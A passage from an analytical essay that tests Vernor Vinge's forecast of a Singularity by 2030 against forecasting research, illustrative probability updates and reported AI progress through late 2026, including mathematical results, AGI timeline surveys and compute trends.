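The window also seems to have allowed for delay. *Excerpts from The Spike*, from Damien Broderick's book about accelerating technology, links the years 2005 to 2030 to a guess that hardware a hundred to a thousand times better than existing machines could match human complexity. At Moravec's rate, hardware would have improved a hundredfold from its 1993 level by about 2006 and a thousandfold by about 2013. On this reading, the remaining years to 2030 were a margin for everything else that had to go right. The margin for software was still a guess, since Vinge had no trend or formula for how long the software would take.

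### One scenario among several

The best defense of Vinge is that 2030 belonged to one scenario, which he never offered as a prediction of the whole future. He held this view well before he gave his advice about trends. Around 1998, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the Singularity as just one possible scenario, Vinge replied that he liked to see it that way, and that he thought it was one of the more likely ones.

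The USENIX talk shows what he meant. Vinge recommended scenario planning, in which people prepare for several credible futures and watch for symptoms of each, because it leaves them more flexible than "betting the farm on one vision of the future". He then gave four scenarios, and based three of them on different outcomes for Moore's law:

- In "The Machines Stop", exponential growth ends in a catastrophic collapse, perhaps because civilisation depends on semiconductors that can all fail together.
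- In "Legacy Software Forever", growth levels off and programmers spend their time maintaining old code.
- In "The Technological Singularity", growth continues for long enough to create successors to humanity.

The fourth, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", needed only a few more years of better hardware, plus some spectacular and malignant software. Vinge therefore treated the hardware trend as uncertain, and the Singularity followed from only one of its possible outcomes.

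This reply removes much of the apparent contradiction. A person can refuse to plan around a single trend and still work out what would happen if the trend continued. It also explains how, that September, Vinge (2005) could rank the Singularity as only the most likely non-catastrophic outcome without withdrawing his forecast.

The reply does not justify the year, because scenario planning can help people notice which future is arriving but does not predict when it will arrive. Vinge still needed the hardware trend, the estimate of the brain's computing power and a guess about software to get from "if growth continues" to "by 2030". He also did not usually make the date conditional on continued growth. His conditions allowed for catastrophes and, later, for the Singularity being impossible, but not for slower progress.

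Vinge's USENIX scenarios did not include a late Singularity either. Growth could collapse, level off or continue, and only continued growth led to superhuman intelligence. He chose the scenarios to mark out "some extremes of the probability space", so he had a reason to leave out the cases in between. But the scenario he most needed to compare with 2030 was one of those cases, in which hardware progress slowed, or software took longer than he hoped, and the Singularity arrived in 2045 or 2060.

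## The case for moving the date, tested against events to 2026

Each year that ends without a Singularity makes one after 2030 more likely, even if computing stays exactly on trend, because it rules out one of the earlier dates while the later ones remain possible. A forecaster who stays equally confident in 2030 therefore needs new evidence that progress is faster than expected.

### What the passing years are worth

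Vinge attached no probabilities to the 1993 window, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that in 1993 he gave a 5 percent chance to a Singularity before 2005, spread 90 percent evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, and left 5 percent for "later or never". By the start of 2018, the period before 2005 and 13 of the 26 years have passed without a Singularity, which eliminates 50 of the 100 percentage points. Of the 50 that remain, 45 are for 2018 to 2030 and 5 are for later or never. The chance of missing the deadline is now 5 out of 50, or 10 percent, double the original figure, solely because those years passed without a Singularity.

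To bring that chance back to 5 percent, the forecaster needs other evidence in favour of 2030. The strength of that evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the Singularity is coming by 2030 than if it is not. At the start of 2018 the odds on "by 2030" are 9 to 1. A 5 percent chance of failure means odds of 19 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be 19/9, or about 2.1.

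| At the start of | Chance of "later or never" | Likelihood ratio needed to hold it at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6% | 1.3 |
| 2018 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 2024 | 17% | 3.9 |
| 2027 | 27% | 6.9 |

Vinge made most of his restatements by 2012, when the passing years had done little to weaken his forecast. Supercomputers that kept pace with Hans Moravec's schedule could plausibly supply a ratio of 1.3. The 2018 restatement needed a ratio of 2.1, which is still modest, and neural networks had improved a great deal since 2012.

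The result depends on spreading the 90 points evenly. If Vinge had put them all on the years 2018 to 2030, the chance of "later or never" would still have been about 5 percent at the start of 2018, and only 15 percent at the start of 2027. He gave conflicting hints about the timing. An aside in his 1993 essay suggests the Singularity would come around 2013, while in *Rainbows End* humanity is still on the brink of it in 2025.

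To see how far a careful forecaster would have moved the date, suppose also that the last 5 percentage points of probability were spread evenly over the years 2031 to 2060. In 1993, the forecaster would have seen a 5 percent chance that the Singularity would come after 2030. If the only new evidence was that it had not yet happened, the year with a 5 percent chance of being too early would be 2045 by the start of 2018 and 2055 by the start of 2027. The date moves 15 years by 2018, although the chance of missing 2030 rises only from 5 to 10 percent. Moving the date is a clumsy way to report such a small loss of confidence. Vinge could have kept 2030 and said that he would now be somewhat less surprised if the Singularity came later.

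### What the conditions do to the odds

The conditions Vinge added to his forecast reduce the need to move its date. Suppose that 3 of the 5 points for "later or never" stood for a catastrophe or for superhuman intelligence being impossible. His 2018 wording excludes both cases, which leaves 2 points for a late Singularity and 45 for one between 2018 and 2030. The chance of a late Singularity is then about 4 percent. Even without any favourable evidence, he could have kept the 2030 date and still been "surprised" if the Singularity had not arrived by then.

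The protection weakens as the deadline approaches. The same calculation gives 8 percent at the start of 2024 and 13 percent at the start of 2027. The result also depends on the invented split. If only 1 of the 5 points had stood for catastrophe or impossibility, the figure for 2018 would be 8 percent.

Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute noted in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) that a prediction with more caveats is more likely to be true but rules out less. Excluding nuclear war weakens Vinge's prediction only a little, because everyone would know whether one had happened. The condition "if such a development is possible" weakens it more, because if 2031 begins without a Singularity, it may be hard to tell whether superhuman intelligence is impossible or just late.

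### How good forecasters revise

The best data on revising forecasts come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency between 2011 and 2015. Its volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events and could change them until the question closed. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed 515 of these forecasters on 481 questions. It measured how often they updated, how large the changes were, and how often they re-entered their previous answer, which the paper called a confirmation.

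They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of a probability and here runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Always answering 50 percent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. In their model, a forecaster who updated much more often than average scored 0.33, and one who updated much less often scored 0.39. Forecasters who made small changes had about the same advantage over those who made large ones, and the most accurate forecasters made changes that were both frequent and small.

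Vinge gave the same years for a quarter of a century, but this is only weak evidence against him. In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov wrote that people with a strong habit of confirming their first answer were generally inaccurate. The effect in the study is small, however. Forecasters who confirmed 37 percent of the time had a slightly worse predicted score (0.37) than those who confirmed 1 percent of the time (0.35). On its own, confirmation had almost no correlation with accuracy, and its effect was no longer clear once the researchers allowed for intelligence and thinking style.

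The study also fits Vinge's case poorly. Half of its questions lasted 81 days or less, while his forecast covered 37 years. The volunteers were restating a probability, but Vinge was restating a limit on the date, often when an interviewer asked whether he stood by it.

The reason small revisions work does carry over. In the illustration, the chance of "later or never" rises from 9.4 to 10 percent in 2017 and from 22 to 27 percent in 2026. Most years justify a change too small to be worth announcing, but the changes add up, and a forecaster who ignores each one will be badly out of date after twenty years.

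### Other dated predictions of AI

Armstrong and Sotala studied forecasts like Vinge's as a group, using a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

Expert dates often differed by fifty years and followed much the same pattern as those of non-experts. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong's rule reduces Vinge's 1993 window to the single year 2017, which was 24 years ahead and so within the most common range. Vinge had hardware estimates to work from, so this doesn't show that he picked a comfortable distance, but habit may explain the gap he left between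 those estimates and the two years that bound his window.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the suspicion that forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the law. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted time to AI. It adds that the law might still hold for predictions of the Singularity, which could save people from death more directly than human-level AI could.

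Vinge's case is ambiguous. Pattie Maes, the MIT researcher after whom the law is partly named, compared predictions of mind uploading with the year each forecaster would turn 70. Vinge turned 70 in 2014, three years before the middle of his window, but he would have been 86 by the end of 2030. He also wrote in 1993 that the Singularity might lead to human extinction, which makes comfort an unlikely motive for his prediction. He died before his deadline and had not moved it closer as he aged.

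Vinge also never moved the date further away, and that is the best reply to the demand that he revise it. If he had kept the midpoint of his forecast 24 years ahead, by 2018 he would have been saying 2042. Instead his limit was only twelve years away, and anyone could see it approaching. The illustrative revisions to 2045 and then 2055 look much like the ever-receding dates that Platt complained about.

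A fixed year makes a forecast possible to score, but it gives no reason to think the year is right. A forecaster can leave the old prediction on record to be scored and publish a new estimate beside it. Explaining which evidence had changed, and by how much, would distinguish the new estimate from a forecast that always stays thirty years away.

### The score so far

Vinge correctly predicted that the Singularity would not happen before 2005, which was worth saying in 1993 given I. J. Good's earlier forecast. But this is little evidence for his 2030 date, because someone who thought the Singularity impossible would also have been right about 2005.

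The thirty-year period in Vinge's 1993 essay ended in March 2023. His belief that superhuman intelligence itself would exist by then was wrong on any ordinary reading. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and the model did well on many written exams but also made mistakes that few adults would make.

In the abstract, Vinge predicted only that "the technological means" would exist by March 2023, and whether he was right depends on what the phrase covers. If it means enough raw computing power, his prediction had come true by 2008, when the largest machines had passed Moravec's estimate for the brain. If it means a complete, working method, he was wrong, since nobody in March 2023 could have built a superhuman intelligence. The phrase could also mean something in between, that the main ingredients existed. Companies were already training large neural networks on huge amounts of text, and if a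 descendant of those systems becomes superhuman by 2030, many people will say that the means were there in 2023. That judgment would need hindsight, and it would be weaker if the decisive methods came later.

The abstract next claims that the human era would end "shortly after", but it gives no date to check this against. As of December 2026, the 2030 limit is still a little over four years away.

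### Where 2030 stands

AI's results in mathematics are the best evidence that Vinge may yet be right. Armstrong and Sotala had cited the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as a problem that needs insight and for which nobody can predict when a solution will come. A proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, December 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

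These proofs go beyond what the best human mathematicians had managed, so they come closer to superhuman intellect than any exam score does. They also weaken the argument that the need for new insights will delay a superhuman mind, because machines may now be able to supply some of those insights. But mathematics is only one field, and its answers are unusually easy to check. Vinge meant an intelligence greater than ours in general, and he didn't specify in his definition how many fields a system must master to count.

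Performance in ordinary work is lower but rising quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at first scored 2.5 percent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, so by this measure the best public model still falls short on most projects. The test also sets a lower bar than Vinge, who predicted greater-than-human intelligence, because a perfect score would show only that AI matches professionals at remote work.

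Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). Minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence) could do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. In an earlier interview, reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* (The Decoder), Legg said that full AGI would follow three to six years later, and superintelligence after that. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, up to new scientific theories.

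Legg's forecast comes close to Vinge's date but misses it. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's intervals would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, and Vinge's event later still. Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded DeepMind, expects AGI with human-level abilities across a broad range in two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. That would leave a year or two to get from human-level to superhuman AI by Vinge's date.

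A wider panel expects a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. This is not a direct forecast that Vinge's date is twenty years too early, because the milestones differ. The panel's is easier in that a 90th-percentile professional is still well within the human range, but harder in that a single occupation where AI lagged could delay it for years after a superhuman scientist existed.

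The panel answered in April and May 2026, before much of that year's progress in mathematics, and such panels have recently underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. This comparison is a good reason to move the 2050 median earlier, but 18 months of errors are too little evidence to determine by how many years.

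Whether 2030 is realistic may depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated this at Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concluded from its report that capabilities there were already improving at least twice as fast as they had before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That would be well before Vinge's 2030 date.

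The extrapolation holds only if AI is the main cause of the speed-up. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic had also bought far more computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026) estimated in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share is less than half once this is taken into account. A feedback loop that needs ever more computers can grow only as fast as the company can obtain them.

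In the illustration, the evidence has to favour "by 2030" by a ratio of about 6.9 to keep the chance of failure at 5 percent at the start of 2027. That ratio seems easy to reach if the alternative is that superhuman intelligence is impossible or a century away, because the results of 2026 would then be very surprising. But those results are almost no evidence against a Singularity in 2033, because 2026 would look much the same in either case. The evidence has made "never" and "much later" less credible, so the main risk to Vinge's date is now that the Singularity comes a few years late.

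### A hardware date and other causes

Vinge based his date largely on hardware, but it could turn out right even if much of the progress came from other causes. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting results from the same computing power, had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The largest may have used more, as someone pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

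Even 10²⁶ operations is far more than the 1993 argument allowed for. A computer with Moravec's estimate of the brain's power, ten trillion operations per second, would need about 300,000 years to perform them. Moravec had estimated the computing needed to run a mind, and AI companies needed far more to train one. If the largest machines had reached parity with the brain in 2012 and then improved only at Moravec's rate, none could have completed such a training run in three months until about 2052.

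Companies got there decades earlier partly by spending more. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. On Moravec's trend, hardware improves by a factor of only about 1.4 a year. Vinge's hardware argument did not account for budgets that quadruple annually.

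Better training data also helped. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using combinations of public methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their experiments were tiny compared with those of the leading companies, so the proportions may not hold for the largest models.

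Progress has also been less steady than a hardware curve. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near doubling in the growth rate of its combined benchmark score to April 2024, the month after Vinge died. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found a sharper change in OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict code before later stages of training. The prediction error had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A steady doubling of chip performance would not produce accelerations like these, and Vinge could not have predicted them from Moravec's curve in 1993 or in 2018.

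Still, hardware and algorithms are hard to separate. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which ideas work. Some ideas also pay off only on a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times more efficient and very large ones four times more efficient. Researchers with the computers of 1993 might have tried that method and discarded it. This supports Moravec and Vinge's claim in Ohio that more powerful machines make the software easier to find.
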